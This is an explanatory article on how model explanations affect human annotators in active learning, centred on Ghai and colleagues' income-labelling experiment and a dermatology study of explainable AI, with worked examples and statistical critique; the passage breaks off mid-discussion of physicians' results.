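# Explanations in active learning: annotators' task knowledge, trust calibration and model maturity

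## How does a model that asks for labels explain itself?

Active learning is a way of training a machine-learning model in which the model selects the examples to be labeled next. Like other supervised learning, it needs labeled examples, such as emails marked as spam or scans marked as healthy. The person who supplies the labels is called the annotator, or in some papers the "machine teacher". Ordinarily, an annotator labels a random sample of the data. In active learning, a program searches the unlabeled data after each answer and selects the example whose label looks most useful for training.

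Active learning exists because labels can be very expensive. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that labeling one minute of speech by phoneme, the basic unit of sound, takes nearly seven hours. Labeling the names of genes and diseases in biomedical text often requires biologists with doctorates, according to the same survey. IEEE's reference page *Active learning* lists medical imaging and materials science among other fields where data are plentiful but labels are expensive.

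In basic active learning, the annotator sees only an example and a request for a label. Researchers have since added the model's own prediction for the example, and then a local explanation, which is an account of why the model made that one prediction. In the main experiment on this, *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) found that explanations helped annotators who knew the task and misled those who did not. Working through one round of active learning by hand makes it easier to see how the same explanation could do both.

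### One round of the loop

Active learning most commonly starts with a small set of labeled examples and a large pool of unlabeled ones. The program fits a model to the labeled set, uses it to score every example in the pool, then picks one and shows it to the annotator. Once the annotator labels the example, the program adds it to the labeled set, refits the model and repeats the process. Ghai and colleagues started each run with two labeled examples and refitted the model after every answer.

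Methods differ mainly in how they score the pool. The usual choice is uncertainty sampling: choosing for labeling the examples on which the model is least sure. One measure of unsureness is entropy. If the model gives probability p to one of two possible labels, the entropy of its prediction in bits is

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. A prediction with p = 0.88 has an entropy of about 0.53 bits, so the program would choose anything closer to p = 0.5 first. Other measures include the model's confidence in its top label and the gap between the probabilities of its top two labels. With only two labels, all these measures rank the pool in the same order, because each depends only on how far p is from 0.5.

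Settles illustrates the gain from uncertainty sampling with two examples. In the first, a model learned to separate 400 generated points from two overlapping clusters. With thirty labels, its accuracy was 0.7 when the points to label were chosen at random and 0.9 when they were chosen by uncertainty sampling. The second example used real newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, and the gap after thirty labels was smaller, with accuracies of 0.73 for random choice and 0.81 for uncertainty sampling. In both examples, the labels came with the data rather than from a human annotator, and they were always right.

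### Feature importance and an invented income case

Ghai and colleagues used census records, and their annotators had to judge whether a person's annual income was above or below $80,000. The model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is. It holds one coefficient for each feature, a feature being a recorded fact such as age or occupation. To make a prediction, the program multiplies each feature's value by its coefficient, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the intercept. It then turns the total, z, into a probability:

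p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Each product is that feature's importance for this person. Feature importance is a local explanation that shows how far and in which direction each input pushed the prediction. A positive product pushes it toward high income and a negative one toward low income. A number such as age enters the sum directly, usually after rescaling. A category such as "divorced" typically enters as 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not, so its contribution is its coefficient when it applies.

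Suppose the pool contains a person for whom the products come out as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Added in turn | Contribution | Running total | Probability of high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Occupation | +0.8 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Education | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| Marital status | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Age | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.45 |

The total is −0.2 and the probability of high income is about 0.45, so the model predicts "below $80,000". The entropy is about 0.99 bits, almost the maximum. The program would select this person for labeling unless someone else in the pool had a probability even closer to 0.5.

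Three of the four features push the prediction toward high income, and the contribution of the largest, occupation, is four times the size of the only negative one. The four contributions add up to +1.0, which without the intercept in the first row would mean a probability of 0.73. A reader who overlooks the intercept will therefore expect the model to predict high income fairly confidently, but the prediction printed beside the chart is the opposite.

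The intercept is the model's starting point, before any fact about the person is added. Strictly, it gives the prediction for someone whose features all equal zero, so its size depends on how the programmer coded them. Here the starting point is low because most people earn less than $80,000, and a good occupation and some education do not quite make up the difference.

Ghai and colleagues drew the five most important features as horizontal bars, green for positive and red for negative, and put the intercept underneath as an orange bar called "base chance". Even with the intercept shown, a few participants wrote comments that showed confusion about how the model got from the bars to its decision. One objected that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000", although the base chance was negative. Only six of the 258 comments showed this confusion, but commenting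 was optional, and people who misread a chart without noticing have no reason to mention it.

The bars measure contributions to z, not to the probability, so a bar of a given length does not stand for a fixed number of percentage points. Education's +0.3 raises this person's probability from 0.38 to 0.45, but it would add less than two percentage points for someone whose total was already 2.7. A chart that shows only the top five features also leaves out the smaller ones, so a reader who adds the bars to the intercept may not get the model's exact total.

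A bare prediction also doesn't show how uncertain it is. Cases with a 0.45 and a 0.05 probability of exceeding $80,000 are both labeled "below $80,000". Uncertainty sampling selects cases with probabilities close to 0.5, so the annotator mostly sees the model's least reliable predictions.

If the annotator answers "above $80,000", the program adds the case to the labeled set and refits the model. The new fit will tend to raise the intercept and the coefficients of this person's features, so the next person in the same occupation will get a longer green bar. The bars may change a great deal if the labeled set held two people before this answer, but the annotator might see no difference if it held two hundred.

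### Why researchers wanted explanations here

The technical literature often calls the annotator an "oracle", and most of its algorithms assume that every label is correct. Ghai and colleagues objected that people make labeling errors even in simple perceptual tasks, and that active learning is meant for jobs where good labels are hard to get. Uncertainty sampling makes errors more likely, since cases that are borderline for the model are often borderline for people too. One member of the research team, who knew the census data and the task well, matched the recorded answer only 75% of the time.

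What the screen shows annotators might affect how many mistakes they make. Rosenthal and Dey (2010) studied this in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*. They reviewed earlier systems that put questions to people and found that these commonly gave the program's uncertainty, some amount of context, context at a higher or lower level of detail, a predicted answer, and a request for feedback. They then ran two studies. In one, people labeled their own data from a program that recognizes activities. In the other, people sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged from a stranger's work activities how interruptible that person was. Showing context, such as the keywords in a document, improved labeling accuracy, and so did showing a prediction for people to confirm or reject. But, as Ghai and colleagues point out, the participants answered an offline questionnaire.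 No model was learning from their answers, so the study could not show what happens when the prediction comes from a model that has seen five examples and whose predictions are still mostly guesses.

A second complaint, made by Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, was that the model in active learning is essentially a black box to the person training it. The annotator learns neither what the model has picked up so far nor what effect the last label had. This makes it hard to judge whether the work is going well, and even harder to know when to stop. Explanations might let the annotator follow the model's progress by showing how it reaches its answers.

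The third motive was that a label doesn't convey the reason for it. A person who moves an email from Bob about hockey into the "sports" folder cannot tell the program that the reason was hockey and not Bob. This is the example behind explanatory debugging, which Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) first proposed in *Explanatory Debugging*. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) turned it into a set of principles and a working program, EluciDebug, in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. The program gives its reasons for each prediction, and the user corrects those reasons.

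EluciDebug sorts messages with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses how often each word has appeared in each folder and how many messages each folder already holds. Folder size works like the intercept in the income case, since it sets the odds before the classifier considers any words. Kulesza and colleagues gave the two factors equal prominence. The first part of their explanation shows the important words, the second shows a bar graph of folder sizes, and a line at the bottom combines the two. They wanted explanations to be complete, meaning that they leave out nothing that affects the prediction. A reader of the income chart who missed the orange bar shows why completeness is worth the space.

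To correct a reason, the user drags a word's bar up or down. The program then adds imaginary occurrences of the word to the folder's count or subtracts them, so that it treats the word as stronger or weaker evidence than the real messages alone would justify. Users can also add or remove words.

Kulesza and colleagues tested this on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations that only let them label messages. Everyone had half an hour to improve a classifier that began with ten labeled messages about hockey and baseball. The group with explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked, although much of that gap came from spotting which words it used. Their final classifiers were also better, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

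That comparison put the labels-only group at a disadvantage, because EluciDebug began with only ten words as features and that group could not add any. When the researchers retrained everyone's classifier on all the words in the labeled messages, the labels-only group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87, because its members had labeled an average of 182 messages each and the others only 47. Correcting reasons improved the classifier more per action, but labels were still necessary, and some users became so absorbed in adjusting words that they labeled nothing.

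EluciDebug was not active learning, because the user decided which messages to look at. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, combined the two ideas and called the result explanatory interactive learning. The program picks an example, as in the loop above, and shows it with the model's prediction and an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the annotator supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but rests on the wrong features, the annotator marks the features that should not matter, and the program makes copies of the example with those features scrambled and the label unchanged. Once the copies are added to the labeled set, the scrambled features no longer predict the label, so the model is less likely to rely on them.

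The method also works for models far less transparent than logistic regression. For those, Teso and Kersting use LIME, which makes many small changes to an example, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The bars then show these weights.

In one test, Teso and Kersting used pictures of clothing with small patches added in the corners. The patch's shade revealed the correct label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on these pictures labelled 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one scrambled copy of each training picture as a correction raised this to 82%. However, the corrections were simulated, and Teso and Kersting assumed that they were always correct and complete. They were therefore still relying on an oracle, which now had to be right about reasons as well as labels.

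In a small study of trust, seventeen students watched three scripted sessions in which a program learned to classify tiny black-and-white images. The images, predictions and labels were the same each time. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed the program had learned the correct rule. The share was 65% when the explanations gradually settled on that rule and 12% when they never did. This is encouraging, but the researchers had told the students beforehand that only the top two corners count, so the students could recognize a highlight in the middle as a bad sign. An annotator who is unsure what drives income can't check an explanation of an income prediction this way.

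Teso and Kersting saw a related danger at the start of training, when the model has little data to learn from and its explanations "can be arbitrarily bad". Such explanations may draw the annotator's attention to irrelevant details. Teso and Kersting suggested showing explanations only after some initial rounds, but noted that a person who sees no explanation can also overlook relevant details. Ghai and colleagues set out to observe annotators labelling for a live active-learning model while seeing its explanations, which nobody had yet done.

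### What the research measures

The most important difference between annotators in this work is task knowledge, or how well a person can do the labeling task unaided. For example, someone who has sold houses in a town for twenty years, unlike a newcomer, can price one from its street and size. Ghai and colleagues measured task knowledge as the share of 20 practice trials a person answered correctly, and they revealed the true answer after each trial.

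Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward an answer they have been given. If a friend guesses aloud that a jar holds 300 sweets, the next person's guess will probably be closer to 300 than it would have been otherwise. This does no harm when the friend is good at guessing. In the income case, though, the model displays "below $80,000" when its confidence in that answer is barely above 50%.

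Overreliance means following a model's output when it is wrong, as when a driver follows the satnav into a road marked as closed. Anchoring, fatigue or a belief that computers know best can all cause it, and counting how often people accept wrong answers is not enough on its own to identify the cause.

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a model and how good it is. A traveler who arrives just before departure on a punctual railway line, but half an hour early on an unreliable one, has well-calibrated trust in both. More trust is therefore not always better, and an explanation that makes people warier of a bad model is useful.

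In active learning the model keeps changing, so the right amount of trust in it changes too. Model maturity is how close a model in training is to the point where more labels stop improving it. Ghai and colleagues located that point by simulation. They fed a model correct labels, watched its accuracy on held-back data level off, and used the model after 200 labels as their late-stage model. A mature model can still perform poorly if its features contain too little information about the answer.

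## What happened to annotators with high and low task knowledge?

Ghai and colleagues recruited their annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. Thirty-seven workers finished the experiment. The researchers excluded one who had failed both attention checks, leaving 36 people, 12 in each of three conditions. In the labels-only condition, workers read a person's census details and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. In the prediction-only condition, they also saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was correct. The explanation condition added the bar chart of feature importance.

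### How the experiment worked

The census records come from a public dataset called Adult Income. It has 48,842 rows and 14 columns, according to Ghai's doctoral thesis, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), which repeats the experiment's results unchanged. The researchers raised the original income threshold from $50,000 in 1994 money to $80,000 to allow for inflation up to 2019. Workers saw eight facts about each person, including age, occupation, years of education and weekly working hours. The researchers wanted a task where common sense helps but the answer still depends on weighing several facts. Explanations can do little to help with tasks people do at a glance, such as spotting a cat in a photograph.

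Every worker taught two models and answered 20 queries for each. The early model had learned from the labeled records of only two people. The program drew this pair at random from more than 100 pairs, each of which gave a model 50% to 55% accuracy on held-back data, because the researchers wanted the early model to be worse at the task than its teachers. The late model began with the same pair and had learned from 200 further queries, which a simulation answered correctly from the census records. A worker's mistakes with one model therefore had no effect on the other. Ghai and colleagues balanced the order of the two tasks. They told workers only that the two configurations differed in starting performance and learning ability, so workers didn't know which was more advanced.

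For training, the workers first received a reference document, which they could open at any time. It listed, for each value of each feature, the chance that a person with that value earned more than $80,000. They then worked through the 20 practice cases that measured their task knowledge. These came before the queries, so the explanations could not have influenced the task knowledge score. Workers were paid $4 for 20 to 40 minutes, and the most accurate 10% received another $2.

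### Accuracy and agreement on average

Ghai and colleagues predicted that annotators with low task knowledge would gain the most from explanations. An annotator who cannot judge a case unaided might still notice a flaw in the model's reasoning. For example, someone who doesn't know what a 39-year-old manager earns may find it odd that the model treats his long working hours as evidence of a lower income, and so reject its prediction.

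Across all the workers, explanations made almost no difference to the accuracy of the labels.

| Stage | Condition | Labels that matched the census | Labels that matched the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Labels-only | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Early | Prediction-only | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Early | Explanation | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Late | Labels-only | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Late | Prediction-only | 58.8% | 55.8% |
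| Late | Explanation | 55.0% | 60.0% |

Each row covers 240 labels, from 12 workers with 20 queries each. With the early model, the workers who saw explanations got 152 labels right, and those who saw only predictions got 149. With the late model, the counts were 132 and 141. Over both stages, the explanation group got 284 of 480 labels right, and the other two groups got 290 each.

Agreement with the model varied more. Workers in the labels-only condition gave the same answer as the model on 247 of 480 labels without ever seeing its predictions. The count was 274 among workers who saw predictions and 295 among those who also saw explanations.

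In an earlier version of the paper, Ghai and colleagues analyzed the same 36 workers by condition and stage alone. They found that agreement differed across conditions (p = 0.049), specifically between the labels-only and explanation groups, but found no difference in accuracy (p = 0.87). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if no real difference exists, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. They concluded then that explanations anchored annotators but did not significantly impair their labels. They added the analysis by task knowledge in a later version.

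The table also shows that accuracy fell between the stages, from about 64% to 56% across the three conditions, so the workers did only slightly better than chance with the late model. Once a model has learned the easy cases, uncertainty sampling selects mostly hard ones.

### What the three coefficients mean

In the later version, Ghai and colleagues tested whether the effect of explanations depended on task knowledge. They fitted a regression for each outcome, with an interaction between condition and practice score. They compared the explanation condition with the prediction-only condition, so the interaction coefficient shows how much the effect of adding an explanation to the prediction changes as practice score rises.

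For label accuracy, the coefficient was 0.67, with a standard error of 0.29 and p = 0.03. (The standard error indicates how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance.) Suppose one worker got two more of the 20 practice cases right than another, a lead of ten percentage points. With both scores in percentages, the coefficient means that this lead was worth 6.7 points more in label accuracy when workers saw explanations than when they saw only predictions, or a little over one extra correct label in 20.

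Explanations more likely helped some workers and harmed others than helped everyone, because the explanation group was about one point less accurate overall than the prediction-only group. A positive coefficient is consistent with both possibilities, since knowledgeable workers would benefit most in either case. If the two groups had similar practice scores, a worker ten points above the average would have gained about 5 points from the explanations and a worker ten points below would have lost about 8. These gains and losses nearly cancel, so the two groups have similar average accuracy.

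The effect of explanations on agreement with the model fell by 7.5 points for each additional ten points of practice score (coefficient −0.75, standard error 0.45, p = 0.10). Explanations thus raised agreement most among the workers who knew least, although the evidence is weak.

The last coefficient concerns wrong agreement, which is the share of false labels among those that matched the model's prediction. The coefficient was −0.89 (standard error 0.45, p = 0.05), so each ten points of practice score lowered the effect of explanations on this share by 8.9 points. The researchers ran the same analysis on disagreements and found no such effect on how often people were wrong to reject a prediction.

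Ghai and colleagues divided the workers at the median practice score. In the upper half, workers who saw explanations gave more accurate labels than those who saw only predictions, and fewer of their agreements were wrong. In the lower half, workers who saw explanations gave less accurate labels, and more of their agreements were wrong. The researchers had expected explanations to narrow the gap between strong and weak annotators, and reported "to our surprise" that it had widened.

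### An invented case of 20 queries

Suppose a model's predictions are right on 11 of 20 queries. Two annotators who know little about incomes answer all 20. The first sees only the predictions, while the second also sees explanations.

| | Predictions only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct prediction | 7 | 7 |
| Accepts a wrong prediction | 5 | 7 |
| Rejects a wrong prediction | 4 | 2 |
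| Rejects a correct prediction | 4 | 4 |
| Labels that are right | 11 | 9 |
| Wrong agreement | 5 of 12 (42%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |

The first annotator agrees with the model 12 times and is wrong on 5 of those. The 7 correct acceptances and 4 correct rejections give 11 correct labels. The second annotator agrees 14 times, is wrong on 7 of those, and gets 9 labels correct. The difference comes entirely from two wrong predictions that the first annotator rejects and the second accepts.

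Agreeing more often would not have been harmful in itself. An annotator who accepted all 20 predictions without reading them would have got 11 right, as many as the first annotator and two more than the second. When a model is right about half the time, people who lean toward its answers indiscriminately accept roughly as many correct predictions as wrong ones, so their overall accuracy barely changes. This fits the real averages, in which workers who saw explanations agreed with the model on 48 more labels than workers who saw no predictions but got only six fewer right.

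A rise in agreement cannot show whether explanations are harmful. Wrong agreement is more informative because it rises only if the additional acceptances are wrong more often than the ones people would have made anyway. The result for wrong agreement is therefore closer to evidence of overreliance, although a p-value of exactly 0.05 makes it fragile.

### Why the same reasons might help one person and mislead another

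Ghai and colleagues proposed that knowledgeable annotators could detect the model's faulty reasoning, while it anchored those who knew less. To spot an error from the model's explanation, an annotator needs some independent standard to check the explanation against.

The sample screen in their paper shows how this could work. It describes a 39-year-old man who has never married, has 13 years of education and works 50 hours a week in an executive or managerial job. The model predicted that he earned less than $80,000. His occupation had the longest bar and pointed toward high income, but his marital status and the negative base chance outweighed it. An annotator who knows roughly how often such managers earn more than $80,000 can question whether the base chance should have so much influence. An annotator without that knowledge sees several plausible facts combined into a conclusion, and the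 chart contains no warning that the weights might come from only two labeled people.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed a more general theory along these lines. To make sense of many conflicting studies of people making decisions with AI advice, they argued that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the advice. Feature bars do this poorly. A reader can check whether a contract contains a penalty clause by reading a highlighted passage, but no arrangement of bars can establish what a particular manager earns. A knowledgeable reader can at most compare the weights with experience and notice when one looks wrong. Fok and Weld also argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation, which would limit how much a better chart could help here.

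The theory fits the experiment's results, but the experiment did not test it. Some workers' comments show that they compared the bars with their own expectations. One asked how private employment could be enough to push a man into the high bracket. But Ghai and colleagues did not break the comments down by practice score, so we can't tell whether knowledgeable workers caught more of the model's errors this way. The reference document also makes the theory harder to judge, because it gave every worker a partial outside standard. Anyone could look up how often managers, or people with 13 years of education, earned more than $80,000. But the document listed the chances one feature at a time, so workers still had to decide how to combine them.

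The word "anchoring" also goes beyond the data. The most direct way to observe anchoring is to ask people for their own judgment first, but workers in the prediction-only and explanation conditions saw the model's answer before giving theirs. The researchers could therefore compare groups, but could not see whether any individual changed an answer.

At least two other explanations fit the same numbers. Low-knowledge workers may have deferred on purpose because they took a detailed chart as a sign that the system was competent. Deferring this way is reasonable with a good adviser, but it is a poor policy with a model that has only two labeled examples. Alternatively, the chart itself may have mattered less than the extra work of rating each explanation, which only workers in the explanation condition had to do. Rating the explanations may have led some people to think in terms of the model's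 reasons and neglect the census details. A group that saw the chart without rating it would have separated these possibilities.

The anchoring account has the advantage of explaining why the lower half could get worse at all. In the invented case, an annotator who tosses a coin for every query and one who accepts every prediction are both wrong on 45% of their agreements on average. Anchoring can therefore raise wrong agreement only in people who had some ability to tell good predictions from bad and stopped using it. If the account is right, the low-knowledge workers knew enough to reject some wrong predictions on their own, but the explanations led them to accept those predictions.

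Other annotation studies give the idea mixed support. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators looked for sponsored posts on social media, some with the help of explanations written by ChatGPT. Agreement with the model's predictions rose in every subgroup that received explanations. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), by contrast, non-expert annotators corrected many of the labels a model suggested. They seemed fairly resistant to the model's errors, which suggests that people without special training do not automatically accept an answer they are shown. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026), a review, still lists as an open question how to balance showing predictions, which may anchor annotators, against hiding them, which may waste their effort on easy cases.

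### How much weight can 36 people bear?

Only 24 of the 36 workers were part of the comparison between explanations and bare predictions. After the median split, that left about six people in each group in the charts. Six people give 240 labels in total over both stages. Even if all six were equally skilled, their accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points from chance alone. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The difference between the effect in the upper half and the effect in the lower half, which is the comparison of interest, has a standard error of about 6 points. A gap of 10 points between the two effects could easily be luck, and real differences between people would add further noise.

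The regressions are somewhat better evidence than the charts because Ghai and colleagues used each worker's actual practice score in them, so the result for label accuracy does not depend on where they divided the group. But the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of 0.67 is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 1.25. A practice score ten points higher could correspond to anywhere from 1 to 12 additional points of accuracy.

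Interactions are hard to estimate. Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) considers how well a study designed to detect an average effect would detect an interaction half that size. His 2023 post of the same name explains the 16. In balanced data, an interaction has twice the standard error of an average effect, so estimating it equally precisely takes four times as many people. If the interaction is also half as large, the number quadruples again, to 16 times as many. The methods blog Data Colada considers a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect. If some condition removes that effect completely, a second study with groups of the same size has a 51% chance of detecting the difference.

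Neither calculation applies directly to this experiment, because the effect here seemed to reverse. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction*, an article for psychologists, treats reversed interactions separately from those in which an effect only shrinks, because the two need different sample sizes. If explanations help half of the annotators exactly as much as they harm the other half, the interaction is twice as large as either effect, which offsets the doubled standard error. Detecting it is then as hard as detecting an ordinary difference between two groups of 12. But to have a good chance of being detected, such a difference has to be about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of human behavior.

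Ghai and colleagues note that their results reached significance despite the small sample, but significant estimates from small studies can be inflated. With a standard error of 0.29, the coefficient for label accuracy had to reach nearly 0.6 to be significant. If the true value were 0.3, the study could have reported a significant result only by overestimating it about twofold. The direction of the effect may well be right, but the estimate of 0.67 is probably too high.

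The p-values add to the doubt. In a footnote, Ghai and colleagues define results below 0.05 as significant and those from 0.05 up to but not including 0.10 as "marginally significant". Yet they call the result for wrong agreement significant at p = 0.05 and the result for agreement marginally significant at p = 0.10. Each p-value is just outside the range for its category. Rounding may explain this, since 0.048 and 0.098 would both qualify, but a few different answers from one worker could have changed either result's category. The three results also come from the same labels, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

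A result like this could have appeared in many of the study's tests. The regressions covered at least eleven outcomes: four measures of the model's performance, four measures of the workers' labels, and ratings of trust, satisfaction and workload. For each outcome, Ghai and colleagues began with interactions between condition and four other factors: stage, task knowledge, AI experience and need for cognition (the inclination to engage in effortful thinking). With three conditions, each interaction has two coefficients, which makes 88 in total. If none of the effects were real, four or five coefficients would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The paper reports seven at 0.05 or below, six of them between 0.03 and 0.05. That is only somewhat more than expected by chance, and it is unclear which of the seven are real.

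The researchers then removed the non-significant interactions one at a time and reported the statistics from the final regression. This procedure, called stepwise removal, makes the remaining results look stronger than they are, because the p-values are calculated as if the researchers had planned the final regression from the start. Correcting for the number of tests would very probably have left none of the three results significant.

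The research team had already analyzed these workers without considering task knowledge before the later version of the paper appeared. Data Colada describes this sequence as a common source of false interactions: researchers get a disappointing result from the main comparison, then divide the participants by other traits until a p-value falls below 0.05. Nothing suggests that Ghai and colleagues did this. They had a plausible reason to examine task knowledge, and people who invent a prediction after seeing the data do not usually invent one that fails. However, they had predicted the opposite result, so the finding is exploratory. It is a good reason to run a larger experiment with the reversal as its stated prediction.

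The model was also simple, a logistic regression with few features whose explanation fitted in one small chart. Ghai and colleagues expected charts for more complex models to be harder to judge, so explanations of those models might mislead more people. Their workers also faced no consequences if the model turned out badly. A bank employee who is responsible when a model misclassifies customers might examine its explanations more carefully.

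### What the practice score measures

Ghai and colleagues assigned the conditions at random, but they could not assign task knowledge. Something else that tends to go with a high practice score, most obviously effort, might therefore have caused the difference. A worker who opens the reference document and thinks about each practice case will score well, and will probably also read the bar chart carefully later. If effort is the cause, explanations help diligent people and mislead hasty ones, and what either group knows about incomes matters less.

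Research on annotators makes this plausible. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) lists motivation and domain knowledge as influences on annotators' performance, and cites a crowdsourcing study in which interested annotators did better work. Ghai and colleagues included need for cognition in their regressions, which may capture some of the difference in effort. But they measured it with two questionnaire items, and a person who enjoys thinking may still hurry through a $4 task.

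The practice score is also imprecise. A person who gets 65% of cases right in the long run will score between 11 and 15 out of 20 in most sets of practice trials. Two workers of equal ability could easily land on opposite sides of the median, so it is uncertain which workers belonged in which half. Errors of this kind usually weaken an interaction, so they are more likely to hide a real effect than to create one.

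The workers may not have differed much in task knowledge. The earlier version of the paper reports that their mean accuracy over the early-stage queries was 65%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If every worker had the same 65% chance of being correct on every query, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. (The thesis reports the 8 points as a standard error, but that would require almost every worker to have scored either 0 or 100%.) The practice scores may have varied more, but there is little sign in the labels of a division between people who understood incomes and people who did not.

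Finally, the score measures knowledge of a particular dataset. The correct answers came from 1990s records with an adjusted threshold, so a worker who knew present-day salaries well could have scored badly. Ghai and colleagues acknowledge that their workers may not have been experts and treat them as stand-ins for the people who would do such a job. "High task knowledge" here means an above-median score on 20 practice cases, minutes after first seeing the task. A doctor who labels scans has years of practice and may respond quite differently to a model's explanations.

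## Does the split between experts and novices appear in other studies?

Most research on how experts and novices use explanations concerns advice from finished models. For example, an AI system suggests a diagnosis, and a doctor accepts or rejects it. The decision affects one patient but does not change the model. In active learning, every label changes the model, so an annotator who accepts a wrong prediction also trains the model to repeat it.

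In both settings, a person reads a prediction with its explanation and decides whether to believe it. Findings about that decision should carry over to active learning, such as whether a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing or whether people who know the subject notice flaws in the explanation. Findings about the overall benefit of explanations carry over less well. Most of the finished models in the medical studies were right on about 80% of cases, so even someone who followed them blindly did fairly well. A model that has just begun to learn may be right only half the time, and its explanations change as it learns.

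### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on pictures of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title. The figures here come from the preprint.

The lay people had to decide whether a mole was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless nevus. They read a short tutorial on warning signs such as an irregular border, tried some practice questions, and then judged 12 images each. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on ten of the twelve, which is close to its usual accuracy.

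Everyone saw the model's prediction in one of four displays. The basic display added only the model's confidence. The others showed a heat map of the regions that had influenced the prediction, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Some participants judged each image before they saw the AI's advice, and others saw the advice from the start.

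The written explanations came from GPT-4V, but a separate image classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnosis and told it to give reasons for it, so it argued for the diagnosis whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4V had no access to how the classifier had reached the diagnosis, so its text did not necessarily reflect what the classifier had relied on. The bars in the income experiment, by contrast, were actual terms in the model's sum.

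On average, the AI's advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Anyone who accepted every prediction would have scored 83.3%. The table shows the change in accuracy for each display, in percentage points.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
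| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong, and in every row the loss is 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain. The explanations seem to have just made lay people follow the model more often. If they had helped people tell good predictions from bad ones, the losses should have shrunk as the gains grew.

Written explanations did best overall only because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the basic display, they added 4.8 points when the model was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of predictions that are right, these effects cancel out when

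4.8p = 6.5(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.58. With a less accurate model, lay people would do better without the written explanation. The early models that Ghai and colleagues used were below this point. The calculation assumes that people would treat a poor model as they treat a good one, and they might not if they noticed its mistakes. It also predicts a very small average cost, less than one percentage point for a model that is right half the time, which is in line with the nearly unchanged averages in the income experiment.

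The evidence that written explanations differ from the basic display is only moderate. Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss is significant by itself (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11). The contrast between them is significant (p = 0.03), but Xu and colleagues tested the same contrast for heat maps and similar images and found no significant difference. There is much stronger evidence that the effect of advice on lay people depended on whether the model was right (p < 0.001).

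Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the model was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations still raised lay accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images did and about 11 points more than heat maps did. Lay people therefore followed written reasons that specialists had rated as poor. This helped them in these cases because the model was right, but they evidently did not treat a weak explanation as a warning.

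### Did physicians resist the model's errors?

The primary care physicians had a much harder task. They looked at a picture of a skin condition and typed their three most likely diagnoses, with autocomplete from a list of 445 diseases. The main conditions were atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. Without help, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The model was right on about 79% of their cases.

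When the model was wrong, none of the displays changed the physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues concluded that the physicians relied on their own training and resisted the model's errors.

But the physicians were right on only 11.5% of cases, so they had little accuracy to lose. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is psoriasis, the model predicts Lyme disease, and the correct answer is pityriasis rosea. If the physician switches to Lyme disease, they have followed a wrong prediction, but their score for that case stays at zero. If the physicians were about as accurate on the cases the model got wrong as on the others, they could have lost at most about 11.5 points there. The lay people started at about 70% and lost at least 14.6 points. The physicians' steady accuracy could mean that they resisted the model's wrong predictions, but on a task this hard, overreliance would produce roughly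 the same result.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups' results are not directly comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. They classified a participant as "deferential" if the participant got no case right that the model got wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

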